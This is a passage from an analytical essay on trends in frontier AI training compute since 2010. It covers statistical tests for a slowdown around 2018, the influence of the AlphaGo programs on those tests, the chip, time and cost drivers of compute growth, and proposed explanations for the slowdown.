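They also fitted lines to record-setting models, those that used more compute than every model before them.

| Record-setting models | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | 7 | 7.2 months |
| 2016 to 2022, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 7 | 8.5 months |
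| 2016 to 2022, without them | 9 | 7.5 months |

Leaving out the two Go programs increases the number of models, because some later models then count as records. With the programs included, the appendix's text gives a doubling time of one year, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table is probably right, since its fitted line rises 250-fold over about six years, a doubling about every nine months.

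Sevilla and colleagues concluded that, without the two programs, the records had grown equally fast before and after September 2015. Their doubling times support this, but about a third of the total growth, in orders of magnitude, happened between the two fitted lines. The earlier line ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the later one starts at 10²¹, more than 300 times higher. If that jump belongs to the earlier period, growth slowed afterwards. The fits are also too imprecise to rule out a slowdown, because each line has only seven to nine models. The interval for the doubling time from 2009 to 2016 runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months.

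Lohn reached a firmer conclusion in 2023 from models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A trend with a kink fit the data better than a straight line by 32 BIC points. Lohn's brief does not give a date for the kink, but Epoch AI describes the slowdown in his results as starting after about 2017.

Lohn's selection rule probably exaggerates the change. If AlphaGo Zero took as much compute as OpenAI estimated, the rule excludes the models from nearly the next two years, including GPT-2, which took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and would have shown compute rising from a lower level. Only models already close to the record remain, which makes the later part of the trend look flatter. Lohn thought compute might be growing more smoothly among AI models in general, but said that testing this would require a representative dataset.

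### Epoch AI's tests on the ten largest models

The ten-largest rule is less sensitive to such outliers. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends with and without a break to the models it classed as frontier, then repeated the tests without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Sample and fit | Lead over a simple exponential | Growth after the break | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two programs, kinked | 20.9 BIC points | 4.2x/year (3.6 to 4.9) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
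| Without the two programs, discontinuous | 19.2 BIC points | 4.8x/year (3.8 to 6.0) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |
| With the two programs, kinked | 37.9 BIC points | 3.3x/year (2.8 to 4.1) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| With the two programs, discontinuous | 44.2 BIC points | 4.35x/year (3.7 to 5.3) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |

(Epoch AI labels the interval for the first break date 80% in the text and 90% in the table.)

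Every version favours a break, and each did so in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. The slowdown doesn't depend on the two Go programs. Without them, the kinked fit still beats the simple exponential by 21 points, which corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1. Hyperbolic growth, which keeps speeding up, scored more than 35 points worse than the simple exponential in both samples.

Epoch AI summarized the result as growth of 4.2x/year after 2018. It does not give the rate before the break, but if the frontier models were spread evenly over the period, the earlier rate would have been about 6x/year. The doubling time would then have lengthened from about four and a half months to just under six. Lyzhov found a much larger change in the record, from ten doublings in three years to less than one.

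The data do not show whether compute also jumped at the break. The kinked fit scores only 1.7 points better than the discontinuous one without the Go programs, too little to choose between them, while the discontinuous fit scores about six points better when those programs are included. The main text of the analysis nevertheless describes the kinked fit, which gives 3.3x/year, as the best for the full sample, although a footnote and the results table give the discontinuous fit, at 4.35x/year, as the better one. Using only the main text's figure therefore overstates the slowdown.

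Cross-validation supports the break less strongly than BIC does. In a sample of 100 models, a BIC lead of 21 points requires squared errors about a quarter lower on the models used in the fitting. But when Epoch AI predicted models it had left out of the fitting, the kinked fit lowered the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous fit raised it to 0.54.

Epoch AI also varied the number of models that count as the frontier. For every size from five to 20, a discontinuous fit beat the simple exponential by at least 37 points. The growth rates are close to those for the full sample, so this check probably included the two Go programs. If so, it shows that the exact size of the frontier matters little, but leaves open whether the break would be as clear without those programs.

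The slowdown appears only at the frontier. For notable models as a whole, the simple exponential had a better BIC than either fit with a break, and the best-fitting kink is towards faster growth. Smaller projects may have continued to grow, or even sped up, while the largest ones slowed.

Epoch AI's definition of the frontier could also produce part of this difference. In its current table, the frontier included every model in the sample until August 2013. In 2016, only six of 15 models ranked among the ten largest at release, and their geometric mean training compute was about 150 times that of all models released that year. By 2021, this ratio had fallen to about 40.

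Growth in frontier compute equals growth in the average model's compute multiplied by growth in the ratio between the two. This ratio rose more than a hundredfold in about three years, because the rule for identifying frontier models became more selective and because some projects actually pulled away from the rest. It could not keep rising that fast, so frontier growth would probably have slowed even if typical projects had kept scaling up at the same rate. Epoch AI could reduce this problem by testing for a break among models a fixed distance above the average, but its 2024 analysis does not report such a test.

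### How two outliers can bend a trend

By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 500 times as much compute as the typical other frontier model of 2017 in the current table. Two such outliers can change the fitted trend both before and after a break.

The invented dataset of eleven models, one a year with compute growing exactly 4x/year, shows why. Suppose two extra models appear in year 5, each with 100 times the compute the trend predicts.

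| Fit | Growth before the break | Growth after the break |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 4.0x/year | 4.0x/year |
| Kinked at year 5 | 6.7x/year | 2.4x/year |
| Two separate lines, outliers at the end of the early one | 7.6x/year | 4.0x/year |
| Two separate lines, outliers at the start of the later one | 4.0x/year | 2.1x/year |

The outliers make both a kinked fit and a fit with two separate lines show a slowdown that didn't happen. In a kinked fit, the two parts meet at the break. The outliers pull this point up, so the trend rises faster before the break and more slowly after it. With separate lines, the outliers affect only the line they belong to.

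In this example, the simple line has a better BIC than the kinked fit by only 0.3 points. The outliers alone are not quite enough to favor a break, but they would strengthen the evidence for a break that already exists. This is consistent with Epoch AI's results, where including the two programs raises the kinked fit's lead from 21 to 38 points.

The programs also affect which other models count as frontier models. They occupy two of the ten places until ten larger models have appeared, leaving eight for other models. This excludes some of the smaller models of 2018 and 2019 from the sample, so the later trend starts higher and rises more slowly. That may explain why including the programs lowers the estimate of recent growth even in the discontinuous fit, from 4.8x to 4.35x/year, although they came out before its break date.

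In the kinked fit, the interval for the break date spans 13 months with the programs included and 34 months without them. The narrower interval is misleading because Epoch AI's table dates both programs to October 2017, and a break just after them improves the fit. The wider interval, from October 2016 to August 2019, more fairly describes what is known about the date.

### Whether to exclude the AlphaGo programs

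Epoch AI left the two programs out of its preferred estimate because they are unusual examples of machine learning. They play a game, and most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. One company also developed both by scaling up a single project, so they provide less independent evidence than two models from different developers would. A trend that depends on them is a poor guide for forecasting the compute of language models.

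But the trend is meant to measure growth in the largest training runs, and the excluded runs were the largest. Any extreme project can look like an exception, and removing such projects after seeing their effect makes the trend smoother than the actual history. Epoch AI also kept other large game-playing systems in the sample. In its current table, the two largest runs of 2019 are AlphaStar, with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, with 6.7 × 10²². Both learned by reinforcement learning, so a rule that excluded systems by type would remove them too.

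The argument that the programs spent most of their compute on generating data has also weakened. Developers now train reasoning models on the models' own attempts at large numbers of problems, and this kind of training may account for about a third of Grok 4's compute. If such compute counts for Grok 4, it should count for AlphaGo Zero too. Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute has no special rule for self-play.

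With the revised values in the current table, the programs would be ordinary frontier models, and including them would hardly affect the trend. This solves the practical problem for future fits, but only because the revised values leave out the compute that made the programs outliers.

The estimates without the programs are the better basis for forecasts, because two models from one project should not determine the recent growth rate. For a history of the largest runs, reporting both versions makes more sense. The growth rate after the break lies between 3.3x and 4.8x per year, depending on the sample and type of fit. Over five years, the higher rate produces about 6.5 times as much growth as the lower one.

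### Whether growth has kept slowing

Several writers expected the slowdown to continue. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Lohn's brief, wrote in 2022 that rapid growth could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun. In 2023, Lohn pointed to the growing gaps between OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-2 followed GPT-1 after about 250 days, GPT-3 came about 500 days later, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after that. OpenAI also said at the time that it was not training GPT-5.

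The gaps do imply slower growth, because each generation used very roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute grew about 50x/year from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but only about 4.5x/year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. However, the series started far below the frontier. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, when the largest model listed in the current table had used almost 500 times as much. OpenAI could grow its GPT models very quickly until they caught up with the largest runs, but could not keep up that pace afterwards.

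The same thing happened to language models generally. Epoch AI found a break around June 2020 among the ten largest language models, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. A kinked fit beat the simple exponential by 15 BIC points and gave growth of 5.0x/year after the break. A discontinuous fit scored about equally well but gave 6.7x/year. This break does not mean that the overall frontier slowed a second time after 2018, because the largest language models were still catching up to it before 2020.

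Later data do not show a further slowdown. Training compute grew about 4.3x/year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI puts growth among frontier language models since 2020 at 5x/year. Neither rate is below the 4.2x/year that Epoch AI estimated for frontier models after 2018. The rates describe different sets of models, so comparing them could miss a small change, but they do not support a continuing decline. Epoch AI wrote in its 2024 analysis that frontier growth had slowed in the previous decade but not in recent years.

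It is unclear how fast frontier compute has grown since Grok 4, because outsiders have no compute estimates for the newest models. A new limit, on the length of training runs, could also slow growth in the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, and runs longer than nine months make little economic sense. If training time then stopped growing and developers did not compensate with more chips, compute growth of 5x/year would fall to about 3.6x/year.

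## What larger runs take in chips, time and money

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer or keeping them busier. All four appear in the formula for estimating compute from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation.

Because the terms multiply, their annual growth factors do too. If a developer doubles the number of chips and makes each run 50% longer every year, and changes nothing else, training compute grows 3x/year.

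Money gives another way to break down the same total:

training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar.

The hardware formula shows what a developer needs for a larger run, and the money formula shows how long anyone can afford to keep scaling up.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each hardware factor for frontier models released since 2018. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

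| Factor | Annual growth factor (80% interval) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50 to 1.91) | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x (1.37 to 1.71) | about 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x (1.36 to 1.48) | about 27% |

Since the factors multiply, Epoch AI calculated their shares from logarithms. The share for the number of chips is

ln(1.69) / (ln(1.69) + ln(1.53) + ln(1.41)) ≈ 0.4.

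If chip speed alone had improved, training compute would have grown 1.4x per year, doubling about every two years. Nearly three-quarters of the actual growth came from developers using more chips for longer.

Among models with a known chip type, chip count and training time, these three factors account for the whole trend. Their product grew 4.3x/year, close to the 4.2x/year from the direct fit. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which would account for about 7% of growth.

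The shares depend somewhat on which models count as the frontier. If the frontier is the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of growth. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x per year.

### How long a training run can get

Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. A long run ties a developer to the chips and methods available when it begins, and a competitor that starts later with better ones may still finish first.

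A simple model shows how this limits a run's length. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Suppose also that the effective computing power it can set up, counting better chips, better methods and bigger budgets, grows by a factor of g each year. A run that starts L years before the deadline then achieves a total proportional to

L × g^(−L),

which is largest when L = 1/ln(g). If g is 2.7, the best length is one year. If g is 7.4, it is six months, so faster progress favours shorter runs.

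Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the longest practical run. For 19 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each would have used if its hardware had run for a year. That hypothetical total grew 3.2x/year (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x), while actual training compute grew 4.8x/year (4.1x to 5.6x). If extrapolated, the two trends would meet in March 2029, when training runs would last a full year.

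Epoch AI's 90% interval for this date is 2026 to 2036 in its summary but February 2028 to November 2030 in its description of the method. The wider interval fits the uncertainty in the 3.2x rate better. A rough check gives a similar date. GPT-4.5's run took about four months, and if run length grows 1.4x/year from there, it reaches a year after 3.3 years, in mid-2028.

The limit on run length could also be shorter or longer than a year. Under Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario for progress and investment, the maximum is six months. If developers accepted three-year runs, training runs would not reach the limit until 2031.

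Epoch AI also writes that longer runs account for about one-third of the 4.8x/year growth since 2020. This does not match its own estimate that runs lengthen 1.4x/year, because

ln(1.4) / ln(4.8) ≈ 0.21,

or about a fifth. Even at 1.5x/year, the top of Epoch AI's interval for the growth in run length, the share would be only 26%. To account for a third, runs would have to lengthen 1.7x/year. The one-third figure probably comes from the analysis of models since 2018, in which training time grew 1.53x/year and did account for a third of growth.

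The error affects forecasts of how fast training compute will grow once runs stop getting longer. If longer runs really supplied a third of the growth, it would slow from 4.8x to about 2.8x per year. If they supplied a fifth, it would slow only to 3.4x per year, and training compute after five years would be 2.5 times as large as in the first case.

### What frontier runs have cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final training runs of 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. A developer keeps its chips after a run, so they charged each run only for the value the hardware lost during it, plus the energy it used. They assumed that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. On this assumption, chips bought a year before a run are worth 72% of their purchase price when it starts. The hardware cost of the run is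 then

amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × years of use × 0.32.

A cluster worth $100 million that trains a model for three months therefore costs about $8 million.

Measured this way, the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4x/year from 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0x to 2.9x. The most expensive were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, 20 times the cost of the run. The purchase cost better indicates who can afford to train such a model, and it grew at a similar rate, 2.5x/year.

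Cottier and colleagues checked their method against cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average but almost the same growth rate, 2.5x/year. The growth estimate depends more on whether it includes models trained on Google's TPUs, chips whose cost the researchers had to estimate because Google does not sell them. Without those models, the cost of frontier runs grew about 3x/year.

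An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, found much slower cost growth for the largest models. Its estimate was 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (1.6x/year) since September 2015, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 2.5x. It used only 25 models, selected for being large for their time. Cottier and colleagues instead used the ten largest models to date, a rule that also gives faster growth for compute. Their estimate of 2.4x/year lies inside the earlier interval, so the two are compatible.

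If costs keep growing 2.4x/year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4.5 fits this trend fairly well. Its chip-hours would have cost roughly $370 million at $2 each. The trend gives about $430 million for February 2025, if GPT-4's cost is first doubled to approximate rental prices.

These figures exclude pay for the people who design the models. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total development cost, including experiments, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for research and engineering staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of that total.

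### What a 3.4-month doubling would have cost

Frontier training compute has grown about 4.2x/year since 2018. If spending grew 2.4x/year, each dollar bought 4.2 / 2.4 = 1.75 times as much training compute as the year before.

That is faster than the improvement in the chips alone. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the amount of 32-bit computing a dollar buys grows about 1.4x/year. Developers have also switched to less precise number formats, which let chips calculate faster. Part of the gap may come from comparing growth rates for slightly different years and models.

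An example shows why nobody could have kept up with OpenAI's 2018 trend for long. It assumes that a run costs $5 million at the start, about the usual estimate for GPT-3 in 2020, and that compute per dollar improves steadily by 1.75x/year. A 3.4-month doubling is growth of 11.5x/year, so spending has to grow by

11.5 / 1.75 ≈ 6.6x/year.

After six years, the run costs 5 million × 6.6⁶, or about $400 billion. If spending instead grows 2.4x/year, it costs about $1 billion.

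The next table varies the assumption about prices. Both cost columns start from $5 million.

| Improvement in compute per dollar | Cost after six years at 11.5x/year (3.4-month doubling) | Cost after six years at 4.2x/year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 trillion | $27 billion |
| 1.4x/year | $1.5 trillion | $3.6 billion |
| 1.75x/year | $400 billion | $1 billion |
| 2.5x/year | $47 billion | $0.1 billion |

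Even if computing had become 2.5x cheaper each year, the old trend would have led to a $47 billion training run by 2026. With compute growing at 4.2x/year, a large company could afford the runs under every assumption in the table.

The example's 6.6x/year is close to Carey's 2018 estimate that cost rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, which is 5.2x to 7.7x/year. If the trend had continued until companies reached his $20 billion limit, the largest run would have been at least 7,000 times as large as AlphaGo Zero. It would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, around spring 2022.

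With slower growth, training runs reach his limits much later. If the cost grows 2.4x per year from GPT-4's $40 million, a single run reaches $20 billion in 2030 and his $200 billion limit for the US government in late 2032.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's finding was a reason to expect slower progress in AI. If compute had grown faster than people thought, the known results had taken more compute to achieve, so each increase had produced less progress. The growth was also less sustainable than people had assumed. Garfinkel compared this with drug development, where researchers usually see rising spending with steady results as a bad sign. He allowed, however, that if AI needed some fixed amount of compute to match human abilities, faster growth would bring that point closer.

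*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, objected that Garfinkel took the progress as known. It treated an AI system's capability as compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse or the systems are more capable than people thought. The author agreed that the first conclusion was more natural, but thought measurements of capability were too imprecise to rule out the second.

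Garfinkel was right that the 3.4-month trend could not last. But progress did not stall when compute growth slowed, since GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models all came after the largest runs had fallen behind that trend. His argument about returns also applies in reverse. Later growth estimates are lower than OpenAI's, so developers achieved their results since 2018 with much less compute than the old trend would have supplied.

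### The projection that costs would pass US GDP in 2026

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend in a CSET report also titled *AI and Compute*. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. But by their own figures, GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, while the trend line was at 20,000 on the day GPT-3 was released.

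The largest training run went from about 50 times above the trend line to 5.5 times below it in less than three years, which is a clear interruption of the trend. The line assumes that compute doubles every 3.4 months. Working back from 20,000 petaflop/s-days at that rate puts the line at about 35 in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 by OpenAI's estimate. Neither model looks impossibly far from the line by itself, and the 5.5-fold shortfall is only about eight months of growth at that rate, so it may look like ordinary scatter.

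Lohn and Musser calculated the cost of staying on the trend. They used the rental price of Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and assumed the chips always ran at full speed. By the end of 2021, the largest run would have cost over $450 million. In May 2023, the cost would have passed the $13 billion it took to find the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would have passed US GDP.

Cheaper computing would hardly have delayed this, because training compute would still be doubling every 3.4 months. The cost would pass GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

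The supply of chips set an even earlier limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. By December 2025, one run on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data center for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, that point would come only a year later.

They used these dates to show that the trend had to end, not to forecast that anyone would spend so much. They forecast that growth would fall below the trend within two to three years, and well before 2026, which was correct. By March 2023 the trend line had reached about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 80 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. They also wrote that growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly, and it continued at 4-5x/year.

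Some of their other expectations held up less well. They expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Efficiency did matter, as GPT-5 showed, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. They also thought communication between chips was perhaps the main obstacle to larger models. Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing, a language model they used as an example, was trained on 4,480 GPUs. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on about 63,000 much faster GPUs.

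### Clusters and chip supply in 2025 and 2026

Lohn and Musser expected hardware to fall behind a 3.4-month doubling. Recent data show how much growth it can support.

The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x per year, doubling every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6x per year. Hardware costs rose 1.9x per year and power needs 2.0x per year. The dataset covers only an estimated 10-20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it could easily miss a large private cluster.

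Clusters with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips within six years. GPT-3 originally took two weeks to train, and Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could train it in under two hours.

Clusters that grow 2.5x/year and training runs that lengthen 1.4x/year support compute growth of about 3.5x/year, less than the 5x/year Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. Developers can make up some of the difference by training one model on several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Some of the gap may also be measurement error, because the rates come from different sets of models and machines.

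Single sites have recently grown faster. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x/year. The largest in September 2024 was Colossus, with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of about 760,000. In the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest site has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

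A site of that size could keep training compute on its earlier trend. If all of it trained one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take

1.5 × 10⁶ × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 s) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and slightly more than what 5x/year growth since Grok 4 would require. It doesn't show that anyone has trained such a model, because developers also use these sites to run experiments and serve customers.

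Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power added each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chips became widely available, and has grown 2.5x/year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3x/year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5x/year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

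The hardware used for the largest training run can grow faster than the supply of chips only if that run uses a growing share of them. With training compute growing 5x/year and runs lengthening 1.4x/year, the hardware for the largest run has to grow about 3.6x/year. If chip supply grows 2.5x/year, that run's share of it rises 1.4x/year.

The largest training run still used a small share of the world's AI computing power in 2024. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that the equivalent of roughly 3.6 million H100s was sold from 2022 to mid-2024, and GPT-4.5's cluster had less than 2% of that computing power. Even if the share grew 1.4x/year, the largest run would take about seven years to reach a fifth of the world's supply. If runs stopped getting longer and training compute still grew 5x/year, it would take three and a half years.

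The companies are closer to the limit, since they need chips for much more than one training run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20-30% of global AI compute in 2025. It reports that spending on compute is growing 4x/year at Anthropic and 3x/year at OpenAI. If the three companies' combined computing power grew 4x/year while the world's grew 2.5x/year, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years. Well before then, as Epoch AI points out, their growth would depend on how fast the industry can build chips and data centers. Speeding that up would be difficult because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

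Money could run short first. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimated that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing 3.55x per year because each year developers spent 2.35x more and price-performance improved by about 1.4x. If spending kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post expressed doubt that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable.

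If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improved, at 1.4x/year. At that rate, it would take about 22 years to match the 2,000-fold increase that the post expected between 2022 and 2028. One commenter thought this was too pessimistic and estimated about 1.6x/year, because chip makers would lower their profit margins and keep expanding production. Compute would then double every 18 months instead of every two years, still far more slowly than it has since 2010.

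## Explanations for the slowdown

Any explanation has to account for two changes: the record for the largest training run barely rose for about three years, and compute for the ten largest models has since grown about 4x/year instead of about 6x/year. The slower growth may come partly from the rule for selecting the ten largest models, and that part would need no other explanation.

### A compute overhang that ran out

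Epoch AI suggests that machine learning had a compute overhang between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments used far less compute than developers could obtain. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could enlarge their runs quickly by adding GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, a run needed a large dedicated cluster and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but is not confident in it.

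If this explanation is right, the number of chips per run should have grown very fast at first and more slowly after 2018. OpenAI's ranges for different years allow a rough check. Between 2012–2014 and 2014–2016, the number of GPUs per run rose from 1–8 to 10–100, and the speed of each GPU rose from 1–2 × 10¹² to 5–10 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Compute per run rose from 0.001–0.1 to 0.1–10 petaflop/s-days. The middle column below compares the geometric means of these ranges, taking the periods to be two years apart. The last column gives Epoch AI's rates for frontier models.

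| Factor | About 2013 to 2015 | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3.3x/year | 1.7x/year |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.2x/year | 1.4x/year |
| Training time (early figure includes utilisation) | 1.3x/year | 1.5x/year |
| Product | 10x/year | 3.6x/year |

Growth in the number of chips slowed by about half, a larger drop than in any other factor, as the overhang explanation predicts. OpenAI's ranges are round numbers for a few selected systems, so the early rates are approximate.

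The record for training compute also stalled at about the level this explanation would lead us to expect, staying just below 10²² FLOP from 2016 to 2019 in Epoch AI's current table of models.

10²² FLOP cannot have been a fixed barrier, because chips kept getting faster. Google trained its 2016 translation system on Nvidia K80 processors. By OpenAI's figures for speed and utilisation, about 1,400 of them would have needed a month to perform 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, reached 1.63 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in actual training, according to Lohn and Musser, so 24 of them could do the same work in a month. If the limit was the number of chips a developer could use together, it allowed nearly sixty times as much compute in 2020 as in 2016.

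Developers usually did not need to build anything for a training run of 10²² FLOP. Such a run would have cost only about $150,000 at the price implied by the usual cost estimate for GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers can rent GPUs for less than $30 million with almost no delay, and that cloud companies often let customers use hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Buying GPUs for $30 million to $1 billion adds about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build. Waiting for hardware is therefore a poor explanation for a slowdown at 10²² FLOP, unless rented chips were too poorly connected to train one large model.

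It is also unclear whether the overhang had run out by 2018. That year OpenAI wrote that most neural network computing still went to running finished models, so companies could move many more chips to training. By 2020 there was much less room to expand. Lohn and Musser describe the system that trained GPT-3 as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world. By their figures, the hundredth-fastest supercomputer of 2021 would have needed two and a half years to train GPT-3, but only about two minutes to train AlexNet. These facts fit an overhang that shrank gradually between 2018 and 2020 better than one that ended at the start of 2018. A gradually shrinking overhang would also fit a gradual slowdown, which a kinked trend can only approximate.

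### From games to language

According to Lohn and Musser, the largest training runs also shifted from image classifiers to game-playing systems in the mid-2010s, and then to language models after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Game-playing systems could use enormous amounts of compute because they had to produce their own training data.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, works out how much hardware this took. In a three-day version of the experiment, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. The post assumes 211 moves a game, and each move took about 0.4 seconds on a machine with four TPUs. That adds up to

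(4.9 × 10⁶) × 211 × 0.4 s ≈ 4.1 × 10⁸ seconds.

Three days is 259,200 seconds, so DeepMind must have used about 1,600 such machines, or 6,400 TPUs. Updating the network took only 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs.

The 40-day version played 29 million games, or about 6.1 billion moves. OpenAI's estimate of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP works out to 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per move. One forward pass through the larger network takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the program ran its network roughly 770 times to choose each move, looking ahead at possible continuations. Learning from a position takes as much compute as three forward passes, and DeepMind trained on about as many positions as the program had played moves. Producing the data therefore took about 250 times as much compute as learning from it.

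Developers of language models could train on text that people had already written, so they didn't need to spend compute generating training data. They also started from a much lower level of compute. GPT-1 used about 1/9,000 of the training compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x/year between June 2017 and May 2024 (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x), doubling every 3.7 months. This is close to OpenAI's old rate for the largest runs. Growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5.0x/year after they reached the overall frontier around mid-2020. If these models were spread evenly over the period, their compute grew roughly 25x/year before then.

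Cross-validation supports this change more strongly than the 2018 break. Allowing for a kink in 2020 reduced the squared error by 18% for the ten largest language models. For the ten largest models of any kind, a kink in 2018 reduced it by only 4% when Epoch AI left out the two AlphaGo programs.

The record for training compute can stay flat even while every active developer is scaling up, if they all start well below it. In the invented example below, the largest game-playing run uses 1,000 units of compute in year 0, and nobody trains a larger one. Training compute for the largest language model starts at 10 units, grows 10x/year until it reaches 1,000, and grows 5x/year after that.

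| Year | Largest game-playing run so far | Largest language model | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The record stays flat for two years and then grows 5x/year. Over all four years it grows only 2.2x/year on average, although the largest language model never grows more slowly than 5x/year. The length of the pause depends on the initial gap and the growth rate g of the models catching up:

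pause in years = log(gap) / log(g).

The real dates fit this pattern reasonably well. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. Growth of 9.5x/year over that time multiplies compute by about 350, so to reach GPT-3's compute at that rate, the largest language models of October 2017 would have to have used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is plausible, since the tenth-largest model of any kind at that time had taken 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

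The shift away from games can explain the slowdown only if AlphaGo Zero's self-play is counted as training compute. Epoch AI's current table seems to leave the self-play out. In that table, Google's translation system held the record from 2016, and it already worked with language. The shift therefore cannot explain why nobody trained a much larger model than that for three years.

The shift to language models can explain much of the flat record but little of the slower growth since. Once language models caught up with the frontier, the ten largest models should have returned to their earlier growth of about 6x/year unless something else had changed, and they did not.

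### Whether budgets reached a limit

Companies may have stopped enlarging their runs because they were unwilling to spend more. One version of this explanation is that language models cost more to train than the earlier game-playing systems, but the rough cost estimates that Sevilla and colleagues cite for three systems seem to contradict this. The last column of the table applies the price implied by the GPT-3 estimate to all three systems.

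| System | Estimated cost | Training compute | Implied price per petaflop/s-day | Cost at GPT-3's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $35 million | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | $19,000 | $2.4 million |
| AlphaStar (2019) | $12 million | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | $9,400 | $1.6 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | $1,260 | $4.6 million |

If the estimates are taken at face value, costs fell almost eightfold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, while compute nearly doubled. A company willing to spend $35 million on AlphaGo Zero could have used the same budget to train a language model more than seven times as large as GPT-3.

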